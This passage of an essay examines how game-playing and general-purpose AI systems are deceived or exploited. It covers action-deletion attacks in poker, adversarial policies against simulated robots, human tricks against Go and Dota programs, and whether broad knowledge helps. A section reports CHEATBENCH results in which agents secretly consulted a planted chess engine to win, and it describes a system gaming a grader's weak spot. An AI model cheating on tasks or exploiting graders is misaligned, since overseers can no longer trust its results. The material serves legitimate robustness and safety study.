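In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) changed games by deleting some of a player's legal moves, much as a broken motor limits what a robot can do. Most of the experiments used agents trained by self-play on variants of Leduc poker, a small game with two betting rounds and three actions. An attacking program learned which action to delete in each situation to hurt the victim most. For comparison, Kujur also deleted actions at random. The victim continued training after the deletions began, but received no signal that an attacker was causing them.

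The table shows the victim's average result per hand. The last column compares the losses caused by learned and random deletion, each measured against the result with no deletion.

| Cards in the deck | Victim's possible situations | No deletion | Random deletion | Learned deletion | Ratio of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | about 50 | −0.10 | −1.17 | −2.57 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 389 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −2.74 | 5.8 |
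| 20 | 1,496 | −0.18 | −0.68 | −3.19 | 6.0 |
| 40 | 5,531 | −0.09 | −0.63 | −3.00 | 5.4 |

Kujur instead divides the raw results, gets ratios that rise from 2.2 to 4.8, and concludes that the attacker's advantage grows with the size of the game. But the advantage stops growing steadily once the deck has ten cards if it is measured from the starting point. In a separate test on the six-card game, learned and random deletion removed actions in the same number of situations. The victim's result was −2.32 with learned deletion and −1.03 with random deletion, so the choice of situations matters.

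The victim may have suffered these losses without misjudging anything. In Kuhn poker, an even smaller game played with a jack, a queen and a king, the attacker forced the victim to call a bet with the jack, the worst card, and to fold with the king, the best. Skill could not prevent losses under those rules.

In another test on the six-card game, most of the damage seems to have come from the missing actions rather than from the agent's unfamiliarity with the deletions. An agent that had trained normally fell from +0.05 to −0.58 when it first met the deletions. After further training with them, its result was −2.65, and a new agent trained with them from the start did no better, at −2.71. If inexperience had been the main cause, training should have reduced the loss. But the opponent was also learning, and could take advantage of a player with fewer choices.

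Agents could work around the deletion of a move when it was predictable. In a chase on a 5 by 5 grid, the victim's average score was 0.70 with all its moves and 0.71 when it could never move up, because it took another route. Learned deletion, which removed moves depending on where the victim was, lowered the average score to −0.58.

### Go on smaller and larger boards

A single KataGo network can play on any board from 9 by 9 to 19 by 19 because Wu varied the board size in training. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every point, so it can in principle process a larger board without new parameters. But it may not play well there, because groups can extend farther than in any training game, and training never required the network to judge such groups correctly.

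KataGo's developers recommend specially trained networks for boards larger than 19 by 19. They describe the build for boards up to 50 by 50 as "just for fun". A 50 by 50 board has almost seven times as many points as a standard board.

The developers also offer a special network for 9 by 9 boards, a size already included in Wu's original training. A network trained on many sizes gets only part of its training on each, so a specialist network can still have an advantage on its own size. The developers' notes don't include matches between the networks, so they don't show how much worse the main ones play on very large boards.

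### When varied training helps

KataGo's range of board sizes shows that varied training can prepare one network for several forms of a game, but such training helps only with the features it varies. The agents that ran past the coin had trained on many levels, but the coin was always at the end. Brown and Young's agents entered a new maze in every episode, but within each stage of training, the goal kept the same colour and shape.

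In the mouse example, a few well-chosen mazes are enough to expose the wrong goal. A mouse that loses more than *C* in each maze with the cheese elsewhere falls outside the accepted margin once *αC* reaches *ε*. With *C* at 0.8 and *ε* at 0.02, the cheese has to be elsewhere in 2.5% of the training mazes. But the designer must first realise that the position of the cheese matters.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a method that can find such mazes automatically. Like MADRID in football, a second program searches for situations where the agent has high regret, which here means scoring far below the best possible player. If the agent always heads for the corner, the search will favour mazes with the cheese somewhere else. In theory, an agent that comes within *ε* of the lowest possible worst-case regret will also be within *ε* of the best score on any mix of the available mazes. In experiments,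 agents trained on randomly varied mazes still learned the wrong goal. Regret-based training was more reliable but did not always succeed.

Random variation in training also gave little protection in Kujur's experiments. Against learned deletion, an agent with standard training averaged −2.45. An agent trained with randomly missing actions averaged −1.82, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. Training with a fixed collection of random deletions gave −2.64, slightly worse than standard training.

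Blüml and colleagues warn that developers may eventually tune agents to the HackAtari variations, which would then no longer test how agents handle unfamiliar changes. Similarly, the repaired versions of KataGo learned to stop known attacks but lost to new ones.

Searching for high regret protects against more than a fixed list of variations does, but the guarantee covers only situations that the training environment can produce. If the program that generates the mazes can move the cheese but cannot block a corridor, training does not guarantee what the mouse will do at a blocked one. The guarantee also requires a reward that remains correct in rare cases.

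## Playing without knowing who the opponent is

Self-play barely varies the opponent, even when it varies the board and the rules, because the program trains against copies of itself. During a match, its search predicts the opponent's replies as if another copy were making them.

Such a prediction leaves out much about a real opponent. People have habits, such as always answering a certain threat in the same way. They may have studied the program's earlier games, or they may be looking for a fault in the program instead of trying to play well. They also learn between games, unlike a program with a fixed network.

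### When the assumption does no harm

A perfect player of a competitive game could ignore who its opponent is, because perfect play guarantees a certain result against anyone. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a tiny game. The program chooses left or right, and its opponent then picks one of two outcomes. If the program goes right, the outcomes are worth 3 and 7 to it. It expects a good opponent to pick 3. If the opponent blunders, the program gets 7 instead, so the opponent's mistake can only help it.

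This reasoning holds only if the program's evaluations are right. Suppose the outcome it rates at 7 is really worth −5. An opponent who chooses that outcome has sprung a trap, but the search treats the choice as a blunder. Something similar happens in the cyclic attack on KataGo. The network wrongly rates the ring as safe, so the search is unlikely to explore the attacker's moves that complete the encirclement.

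Even when its evaluations are correct, a program that assumes its opponent is a copy of itself can pass up chances to win. A risky move may win against a player who tends to miss a certain reply, but the search rejects it because a copy of the program would find that reply. A much stronger program can win an even game without such moves, but it may need them when it starts far behind.

### Partners who do not play like the program

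When two players share a goal, one player's mistakes hurt both. In a second small game by Carroll and colleagues, the program goes left because it expects its partner to choose the outcome worth 8 to both. But the partner chooses differently, and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

The researchers tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then plate and serve it. Some agents trained by self-play. Others trained with a model of a human partner, a small network that imitated recordings of people playing together. The researchers had about 16 recordings for each of five kitchens.

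The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with a separate model of a human player. Training each agent with a population of others instead of a single copy did not solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agents trained with the human model scored higher than both other types in three kitchens and about the same as the better of those two types in the remaining kitchens.

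In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one. It waited for its human partner to deliver a soup from that pot while the partner was filling the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually expected everyone to walk in the same direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The gap between the agents was smaller with real people than in simulation, probably because people worked out what the agent would do and adjusted.

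The human model behaved more erratically than a trained agent, so it may have helped simply by exposing its partner to more situations. Carroll and colleagues did not rule this out, but they thought it unlikely because a planning program that can compute a plan from any situation also did badly when it expected an ideal partner. *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2022) later showed that human data is not the only remedy, since its agents coordinated with people without being trained on any. The agents' networks could relate features of an action to features of what the agent observed, much as a person holds up three fingers to ask for three objects.

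Searching for high-regret situations made the mouse in the maze more reliable but worked less well for cooperation. In *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025), agents coordinated better with a simulated human in all five test kitchens when the training method selected kitchens by the pair's score instead of by regret.

OpenAI Five, a program for the team game Dota 2, is an apparent counterexample. It trained with copies of itself in every role, yet OpenAI (2019) reported that it could also play on mixed teams with people, which surprised its developers. Carroll and colleagues suggest that such teams may do well because of the program's individual skill rather than its coordination with partners.

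### Players who learned a program's weaknesses

People were giving Go programs enormous handicaps and still beating them long before these programs learned by self-play. In August 1998, the computer scientist Martin Müller, a strong amateur, gave The Many Faces of Go 29 stones, more than three times the usual maximum, and won by six points. According to Müller's *Two Representative Computer Go Games*, the program was one of the best in the world, and it won a major computer tournament a few months later. It was known for its tactical fighting, but its aggression backfired against Müller. A year earlier, according to Müller's *Computer Go Game Records*, the professional Janice Kim had narrowly beaten another leading program, Handtalk, after giving it 25 stones.

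Müller and Kim were far stronger players than the programs, so their wins don't show how much they relied on particular weaknesses. Jean-loup Gailly's results are better evidence, because he was only a middling amateur. In 1998 he gave a leading program 20 stones and beat it. According to the match records on computer-go.info, he won mainly because he had spent many games learning to exploit it, though he may have faced a weaker commercial version. This became harder from 2008, according to the same source, when the leading programs began to choose their moves partly at random, so a player could no longer count on a program to repeat a blunder.

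Self-play did not put an end to such tricks. In Dota 2, each player controls a hero, while streams of computer-controlled soldiers called creeps attack the enemy's towers. In August 2017, OpenAI's program for one-against-one games beat several top professionals, including a former world champion. One of them, Sumail, called it unbeatable. OpenAI also set it up at a public event, where people played more than 1,000 games and tried to beat it by any means. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes three methods that worked:

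- A player could lure newly arrived creeps into chasing him around the map. Dozens would end up following him, and the program's tower eventually fell.
- Two items bought at the start made a player faster than the program, which allowed an early kill. One more kill then won the game.
- Very good players could kill the program at the outset by landing three to five attack spells in quick succession.

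The program had trained with a limited list of purchases, so it had no experience of some items that people buy. A professional named Pajkatt beat it with an unusual early item, and OpenAI added that item to the list. OpenAI expected the three methods to need similar fixes. Self-play was unlikely to reveal the creep trick, because a copy of the program would have little reason to lead a crowd of creeps in circles.

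OpenAI Five, which played the five-against-five game with a limited choice of heroes, was much harder to trick. It trained on about 45,000 years of simulated play, with 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against older versions. After it beat the world champions in April 2019, OpenAI let the public play it for four days to see how exploitable it was. The program won 7,215 competitive games and lost 42, according to ONE Esports. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* gives fewer wins but the same win rate.

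One team won ten games in a row by splitting up to attack in different places. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* points out that OpenAI had switched off the program's learning for the event, so teams could repeat whatever worked. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that people find in hand-programmed bots. That is an improvement on 2017. But 7,257 games are a small search compared with the million training games used to develop the cyclic attack, and no one trained an adversary against OpenAI Five during the event.

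### StarCraft players facing an unfamiliar opponent

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, trained against a wider range of opponents. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes how the program first imitated recorded human games and then played in a league of programs with different aims, such as beating one particular rival. DeepMind hoped this would make it more robust, since professionals had found it easy to provoke earlier StarCraft programs into mistakes.

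In December 2018, AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, five games to none each. MaNa then won a live game against a new version on 24 January 2019. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) writes that MaNa exploited a blatant failure in how the program managed its units.

That version could see only one part of the map at a time, as a human player does, and had trained for only seven days. Korzekwa suspects that these two handicaps explain the loss better than a flaw that had been there all along, but one game against an unfinished program is not enough to tell.

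In the earlier games, the human players lacked knowledge of their opponent. Fortune (2019) quotes TLO on how hard it is to play an unfamiliar opponent that behaves nothing like a human. MaNa said afterwards that he had realised how much his play depended on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions. The two men also faced 11 different versions of AlphaStar in 11 games, so they had little chance to learn a weakness in one game and use it in the next. When DeepMind put AlphaStar on the public ladder in July 2019, it played anonymously, so most opponents would not know they were facing a program.

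### A robot that loses to an opponent on the ground

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) reports a case in which programs were safer with less information about their opponents. The team trained adversaries to beat simulated robots that other researchers had trained through self-play. This method later became the basis for the attacks on KataGo.

In one game, a two-legged runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The adversarial blocker falls to the ground in a contorted position and never gets up to block the runner, but the runner often falls over anyway, without any contact. The adversary needed about eight hours of training on four processor cores, less than 3% as much training as its victim.

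To find out why the runner lost, the researchers replaced its information about the blocker's position with a fixed value, as if the blocker had never moved from a typical starting position. The table shows how often the blocker won.

| Runner | Normal blocker | Blocker on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Does not see the blocker | 78% | 1% |

Sight helps the runner against a normal blocker but causes it to lose to the adversary. By these figures, a runner that meets both kinds of blocker would do better without sight only if the adversary makes up more than about 27% of its opponents.

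The adversary had found particular postures that disrupted the runner's control of its own body. A strange posture alone was not enough, since a blocker that did nothing and one that moved at random each won less than 1% of games. The method was less reliable in other games. In sumo wrestling, where a player loses by falling, the adversary knelt in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of its games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won less often than ordinary opponents did.

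The finding runs against a well-known result in decision theory, which Gleave and colleagues cite. An ideal reasoner can never expect to do worse by receiving free information, because it can always ignore what doesn't help. A person would walk past someone lying on the floor, but the runner's network had not learned to ignore anything. In training, the blocker's posture had been a useful guide to what the runner should do next, and the network kept using it after it became misleading.

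Each added input therefore gives an opponent something else it may be able to manipulate. Gleave and colleagues found some support for this when they changed the robots' bodies. The attack was much weaker in sumo between four-legged robots, where the adversary's posture supplied 15 of the victim's input values instead of 24. But a four-legged robot is also harder to topple, so this comparison does not show how much the number of inputs mattered.

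The experiment is only limited evidence that ignorance helps. The researchers tested the blinded runner only against an adversary that had trained against a sighted runner. An adversary trained against the blinded runner might have found another way to win, and ordinary blockers already beat the blinded runner most of the time. The experiment also concerned the opponent's posture, not its identity or goal. A runner that knew its opponent's goal would still have needed to learn how to use that knowledge.

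Further training gave the same mixed result as in Go. When the runner trained against both the adversary and a normal blocker, the adversary's win rate dropped to around 10%, but the normal blocker's rose to 57%. A new adversary then beat the retrained runner at least as often as the first had beaten the original, though it had to win differently, by lying down where it would physically trip the runner.

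### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026, the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one in Seoul. He began each game with two handicap stones, worth about 18 points. Shin chose two because he thought that people could not beat the program in an even game and that three stones would give him the advantage. The results in the table come from International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

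| Date | Winner | Margin | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | KataGo | Shin resigned | 245 |
| 19 July | Shin | 4.5 points | 290 |
| 21 July | Shin | 11.5 points | 221 |

Shin had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had 20 seconds for every move. KataGo also had to stop calculating during Shin's turns, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). These limits helped Shin, but KataGo was still strong. It could reportedly examine 26,000 variations in 20 seconds. If that figure refers to visits, it is more than six times the 4,096 that Wang and colleagues used in many of their tests, and KataGo was already far stronger than any human with 4,096.

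Shin planned to avoid fighting and protect his lead. KataGo upset the plan with its second move of the first game, when it approached a corner stone from an unusual distance. According to Son, who covered the game for the Korea JoongAng Daily, Shin thought the move might have lost KataGo about a point, but said it made a month of preparation useless. In the middle of the game, Shin tried to split White's groups, lost his lead and then lost five stones in a corner. KataGo had no information about his preparation and disrupted it by accident, because a program that does not follow human conventions can be hard to prepare for.

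In the second game, Shin simplified the position early by playing the "flying dagger", a long corner sequence that professionals know from studying AI programs and that had earlier put the vision transformer behind. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that about a quarter of the board was settled after 53 moves. That left KataGo less room to catch up. Shin later abandoned his plan to avoid fighting and cut through a large white group in the centre, after checking that he had enough time to read out the consequences.

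Korea JoongAng Daily instead attributes the choice of the corner sequence to KataGo and remarks that the program did not account for its opponent being Shin, whose style is close to a program's. The sequence is dangerous for most people because a single wrong move can badly damage their position, but Shin played it without an error. A player who knew him might have avoided a line he had memorised and looked for something unfamiliar, such as the odd move in the first game.

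Shin started all three games with a 99% chance of winning, according to computer estimates. He won the third by building territory, and his estimated chance never fell below 95%. Such estimates assume that both sides play like the program from then on, so they are a poor measure of a person's chance of keeping the lead. Shin had never beaten a comparable program in practice with two stones, and some analysts had thought that a person might need six.

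The match was too short to measure the gap between them. A player with a 30% chance in each game would still win at least two games out of three about 22% of the time. Shin said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently at this handicap.

Shin won the match by holding on to his lead and fighting accurately, not by deceiving the AI as Kellin Pelrine had. No account of the games describes a cyclic attack. Shin had spent months studying KataGo, but he used what he learned to play good Go. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commented on the match, told The Korea Times that winning even with a three-stone handicap would have been difficult if people had not spent the past ten years learning from AI.

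People can also assume too much about a program. Yangcheng Evening News observes that when KataGo ignores a group that is not yet safe, a human opponent will almost always believe the program has a reply ready. That belief is usually sensible, but in the cyclic attack KataGo ignored the encirclement because it had misjudged the danger.

Shin named one weakness in KataGo after the last game. "Even when it is behind, it doesn't take desperate risks," he said. A person who is losing may notice that the opponent is tired or short of time and try a move that works only if the opponent makes a mistake. A program whose search assumes that the opponent will reply as the program would has little reason to pick such a move, since a copy of the program would refute it. KataGo probably missed some chances because of this assumption in games that it started 18 points behind. It is unclear how many, because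 a gamble that fails against a player as accurate as Shin only increases his lead.

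## Whether wider knowledge makes a system harder to deceive

Wider knowledge might make a program harder to deceive, because a person can notice things about an opponent that KataGo has no input for. But the Go defeats may instead result from the way KataGo was trained. It uses deep learning, which adjusts a large neural network until its outputs fit many examples, and this method may leave weak spots in any system, however much it knows.

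The two explanations lead to different expectations about general-purpose models, which are trained on broad data and used for many tasks. Large language models, the main example, have training data that covers Go, confidence tricks and cheating at games, but they are also deep neural networks.

### Narrowness or deep learning

If game-playing models are easy to deceive because their knowledge is narrow, they should become harder to deceive as it widens. A model with general knowledge about traps could treat an opponent's deliberately bad moves as a possible trap. A model with knowledge of many games could work out a changed rule by comparison with other games. Blüml and colleagues leaned toward this view, attributing people's success at altered Atari games partly to prior knowledge.

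In *David beats Go-liath* (2023), a response to Kellin Pelrine's wins, Gary Marcus blamed deep learning instead. Marcus, a scientist and author who is sceptical of current AI, had always wondered whether AlphaGo understood Go deeply or relied partly on huge amounts of data. He compared the Go programs' blunders to driverless cars' trouble with rare situations and to the strange errors chatbots were making at the time. He thought nobody could be sure that a deep learning system would apply what it knows to new circumstances. Chatbots know far more about the world than KataGo does, so if he is right, wider knowledge does not solve the problem.

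Gleave and colleagues expect trouble in broader systems for a different reason. The attacks on KataGo showed that capable systems can still have weaknesses like image classifiers' sensitivity to static, which many people had expected to disappear as systems improved. They conclude that worst-case performance lags behind typical performance, and they warn that powerful future systems may also fail in surprising ways.

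The Go results support only part of that conclusion. They show that great skill at a task does not protect a system from a trained attacker. But every program that lost knew only Go, so the results cannot show whether wider knowledge would have protected it.

Marcus worries about any unfamiliar situation, including one that arises by chance, while Gleave and colleagues worry about an opponent who searches for a weakness. A model that learned new games easily would address much of Marcus's concern but could still lose to such an opponent.

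### Learning games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 turn-based games that tests how well a player copes with something new. The player gets no instructions and must discover by trial and error what the controls do and what the goal is. The designers kept cultural knowledge out of the games so that players would have to reason rather than remember. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports that at least two people without special training have solved each game.

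At first, general-purpose models failed almost completely. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

These models' broad general knowledge sometimes misled them. ARC Prize examined 160 of their runs with AI coding tools, checked the findings by hand, and found that both models repeatedly mistook unfamiliar games for known ones, such as Tetris, Sokoban or Pong. GPT-5.5 treated one game as Breakout, although it was about key combinations. The model built a theory of the whole game from a slight visual resemblance and wasted its actions testing it. KataGo cannot make this mistake because it was trained only on Go.

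Early success could also mislead a model. In one game, Opus 4.7 wrongly assumed that a click teleported its character, but the assumption worked well enough for it to finish the first level in 37 actions. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on targets to fill them and never recovered. Early rewards had similarly misled the agents that ran past the coin.

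GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did far better. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports its scores with two harnesses, which are programs that connect a model to a task. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

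| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies because it gives them all the same interface. At low effort, the same network scores 17.5% with one harness and 98.0% with the other. Its general knowledge is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how much it retains about the game from one move to the next.

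Astra also needed little practice. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter harness, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI systems even after the systems could finish the games.

In a separate test, Astra could run its own code and wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards and patrols, it wrote one program to find routes, one for combat, one to predict the patrols' movements and one to compare Astra's predictions with what happened. This kind of comparison can reveal that a game no longer works as the player expects, and narrow systems are supposed to lack it.

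Such a check would catch a wrong idea about the rules as soon as a prediction failed, but it would not stop every deception. In the cyclic attack, every move is legal under the rules KataGo uses, and nothing contradicts its evaluation until the ring is almost lost.

Astra's scores are strong evidence that a deep learning system can handle unfamiliar games, but weaker evidence that wider knowledge made the difference, because GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 also had broad training and scored below 1%. Astra must have improved in some other way as well, and the scores do not show how. The games also involve no deception. Their rules and goals are fixed, and ARC Prize acknowledges that they do not represent the complexity of the real world.

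### A general-purpose model that wrote its own chess engine

In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) tested whether general-purpose models get better at games through experience. The models' networks stayed fixed and each game began with a fresh context, but between rounds a model could review its training games and write notes and programs for later ones. In chess, the models played against the program Stockfish at reduced strength. The researchers measured progress in separate test games that the models never reviewed.

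GPT-5.6 Sol began by choosing each move itself and scored close to 0%. In one test game, its eleventh move lost a pawn and then a knight, and it lost the game. After its first review, it wrote a chess engine, a program that looks ahead through possible moves. By round 18 the engine was choosing every move, and it beat Stockfish at the same strength by checkmate on move 42. In the later rounds, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.9%, with a draw counting as half a win.

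The model improved by building a narrow system, a chess engine, to play for it. In its notes, it attributed its early losses to unsystematic play that missed captures and allowed checkmate in one move. Its general knowledge of chess and programming let it replace that play with the engine's better play, but the engine contained only chess knowledge and may have weak spots of its own.

A system that can change after a defeat still has an advantage over KataGo's fixed network, but some of the changes were very limited. In a training game, GPT-5.6 Sol made a queen move that worsened its position by about a pawn, and it then set its engine to avoid that move in that exact position. The position came up again two rounds later, and the engine chose a better move. The instruction is useless in any other position, so it is even narrower than KataGo's early repairs.

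From the fifth round, GPT-5.5's notes and code ruled out an early knight capture that loses material. But its program looked up prepared opening moves before applying those checks, so it still made the capture in round 20 and lost the game.

If an opponent keeps inventing new tricks, it matters how cheaply the victim learns from each defeat. Singh and colleagues call this property plasticity. In its simplest form, they calculate it as

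plasticity = (S_T − S_0) / C_T

where *S_0* is the test score at the start, *S_T* the score after *T* rounds and *C_T* the cost of the learning up to then. Their main results use a smoothed version that stops counting once a model has made 90% of its estimated total gain. Across chess, Go on a 5 by 5 board and the board game Hex, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 298 percentage points per $1,000 and Claude Fable 5 gained 57. (The rate can exceed 100 because learning cost much less than $1,000.) Fable was the stronger player in the end, with its score in the harder chess test rising from 37.5% to 73.3%. Several other models barely improved, and a few got worse.

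The gains from learning were usually smaller or less consistent against opponents stronger than those in training. In NetHack, a dungeon-exploration game in which the player sees only part of the dungeon, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score fell from about 570 to 420 over 40 rounds. In one game it mistook an open door for a wall because the text display used the same symbol for both, so it concluded that there was no way on and turned back. Claude Opus 5.5 got past the same door.

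The chess models had expert help because Stockfish, at its highest skill setting, graded every move of their training games. They also used extra computing to review games and write programs, and Singh and colleagues did not separate the benefit of this computing from the benefit of experience. The opponents were ordinary game programs designed to play well, so an adversary trained to beat the engine that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote would be a harder test.

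### Turning the chessboard around

General-purpose models can also fail at a game whose rules they have learned. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared six such models' judgements of chess positions before and after changes that should not affect who is winning. The hardest test used positions without pawns and rotated the board by 180 degrees. Pawns are the only pieces whose direction of movement depends on their colour, so without them, and without castling, the rotation does not change the position's value to either side.

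The models received each position as a line of text and gave a score in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Hu and colleagues counted two scores as consistent if they differed by at most 300 centipawns, roughly the value of a knight or bishop. The best model was consistent on 10.6% of the 500 pairs and the worst on 1.6%. GPT-5.1 gave ordinary scores to both positions in 366 pairs, and in 352 of those they differed by more than 300 centipawns.

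The models often misread the board. Together, they declined to score 1,367 rotated positions, compared with 355 of the originals. Of these refusals, 818 included the claim that one side had more than one king, although each side always had exactly one.

Hu and colleagues suspect that the models learned from ordinary game records, where the text lists Black's side of the board first and White's last. After rotation, the white king stood on one of the two rows farthest from its usual side in 444 of the 500 positions. If this explanation is right, the models failed much as KataGo did with rings. Every fact they needed was in the input, but in an arrangement rare in training.

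Smaller changes caused fewer errors. The researchers also mirrored boards from left to right, swapped the colours and described positions in ordinary sentences. Among pairs where a model gave two ordinary scores, 13.0% to 40.9% were inconsistent, depending on the model.

These results date from late 2025, and five of the six models answered without reasoning step by step. The sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoned first and also failed the rotation test. The positions were unusual even before rotation, because the researchers made them by playing random moves and then removing the pawns. A newer model such as GPT-6 Astra might do much better.

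The study also cannot show that broad models are less consistent than narrow ones. Hu and colleagues kept only pairs that Stockfish scored almost equally, so the test excluded positions where Stockfish would have failed. They cite earlier work in which both Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, a program that learns by self-play, failed similar checks. Stockfish became much more consistent when it searched more deeply.

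Nobody chose the rotated positions to deceive a particular model. An opponent trying to deceive a general-purpose model could also use text. Gleave and colleagues note that adding a distracting sentence to a paragraph could badly damage a language system's performance without affecting people. An opponent can reach a Go program only through moves, but an agent that reads messages, files and web pages takes in many sentences that someone else controls. Wider knowledge may help the agent recognise a misleading sentence. But the simulated runner did better when it could not see its opponent, and the agent may likewise lose because of information that a narrower system would never receive.

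### Winning without playing better

A broader system can also fail in a way that KataGo cannot. KataGo can only output moves, so it has to win on the board, but an agent that can read files and run programs may find a way to win without outplaying its opponent.

*CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents take opportunities to cheat. In the board-game tasks, an agent starts a game of chess or Go from a favourable position and tries to beat another model. The surrounding files contain a clue to a game engine that the agent could consult. The benchmark counts it as cheating if the agent consults the engine, but not if it only finds the clue. There are nine other categories, including mathematics, writing and programming.

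| Agent | Developer | Cheating in board games | Average over all ten categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 100% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 93% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | 82% | 72% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 50% | 39% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 34% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 25% | 47% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 2% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | 11% |
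| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 0% | 75% |

All nine are general-purpose systems, but their cheating rates in board games range from 0% to 100%, so broad knowledge and access to files make this kind of cheating possible but not inevitable. Good behaviour in one setting also does not reliably predict good behaviour in another. DeepSeek V4 Pro never cheated in board games but has one of the highest average cheating rates. Phan and colleagues caution that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they had planted.

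How an agent interprets its situation can strongly affect its behavior. In a separate chess test, Phan and colleagues changed one sentence of the instructions and ran each version 20 times. When the stated aim was to measure the agent's ability to beat the best chess algorithms, GPT-6 Astra consulted the engine in 90% of games and Claude Fable 5.1 in 30%. When the wording was changed to "chess ability with other players", the rates fell to 15% and 0%. No agent can beat the best chess programs on its own, so the original wording may have left it unclear what kind of help was acceptable.

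Telling agents not to cheat helped some more than others. With "Don't cheat!" added to the chess instructions, Astra and Fable never cheated, but Gemini 3.8 Flash still cheated in 87% of games.

Agents that noticed something suspicious were not reliably more careful. Across the benchmark, agents cheated in 74.6% of the runs where they voiced suspicion that someone was testing their honesty, and in 62.3% of the other runs. This difference does not show that suspicion causes cheating, because finding the planted clue gives an agent both a reason to be suspicious and an opportunity to cheat. But the argument from narrowness assumes that a system able to detect a change in its situation will respond well to it, and these agents often did not.

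A system with wide knowledge can also become the attacker. Gleave and colleagues described this danger in 2023 for cases where one AI system grades another's work. If the grader has a weak spot, the other system may earn a higher grade by exploiting it than by doing the task. Wider knowledge would help it deceive the grader, which is a reason to keep some systems ignorant of matters outside their task.

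### A comparison that could settle the question

Comparing GPT-6 Astra with KataGo cannot isolate the effect of wider knowledge, because the two systems also differ in their design, their training and their ability to reason in words. The attacks on KataGo were developed by training an opponent to beat it, and none of these experiments involved training an opponent to beat one particular general-purpose model.

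A better comparison would use Go programs of the same design that are equally strong in ordinary play. One would train only on Go. Another would get the same Go training and also train on other games and on writing about how people play, including how they set traps. A control program would use the same amount of extra computing for more Go training, in case extra training of any kind helps. Researchers would then train an adversary against each program and record how much computing the adversary needed to win half its games.

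If narrowness is the main fault, the program with wider knowledge should take far more computing to beat than either of the others. If deep learning is at fault, all three should take a similar amount, though perhaps with different attacks. Researchers could test the second explanation directly by keeping a program narrow and changing how it learns or reasons, for example by adding the explicit logic that Bram Cohen recommends. The vision transformer experiment did something similar by changing the network's architecture, and the weakness remained.

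In a cheaper experiment, an existing general-purpose agent would take most of its moves from KataGo but could overrule it. Before the first game, researchers would give the agent the advice about rings that Go players give novices. They would then train new adversaries against the agent and KataGo together. If the agent also stopped attacks that nobody had described to it, that would be good evidence that wider knowledge can protect a narrow program. If it stopped only attacks it had been told about, the case against deep learning would be stronger.

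## Making an AI ignorant of the world on purpose

KataGo cannot cheat by consulting another engine, as some general-purpose agents did. Some researchers want to use such narrowness as a safety measure. A system that does not model people is less able to manipulate them, and a system with no goals beyond its task has no reason to interfere with anything else. Limiting what a system knows affects its ability to detect deception differently from limiting what it pursues.

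### Leaving out models of minds

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI that can model minds only in as much detail as a list of approved models allows. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "genie" to mean an AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for its user. The behaviorist version would understand materials and machines extremely well but have only crude models of people, other AI systems and itself. This would make it harder for the AI to manipulate its programmers, and make the AI less likely to simulate a person in such detail that the simulation could suffer.

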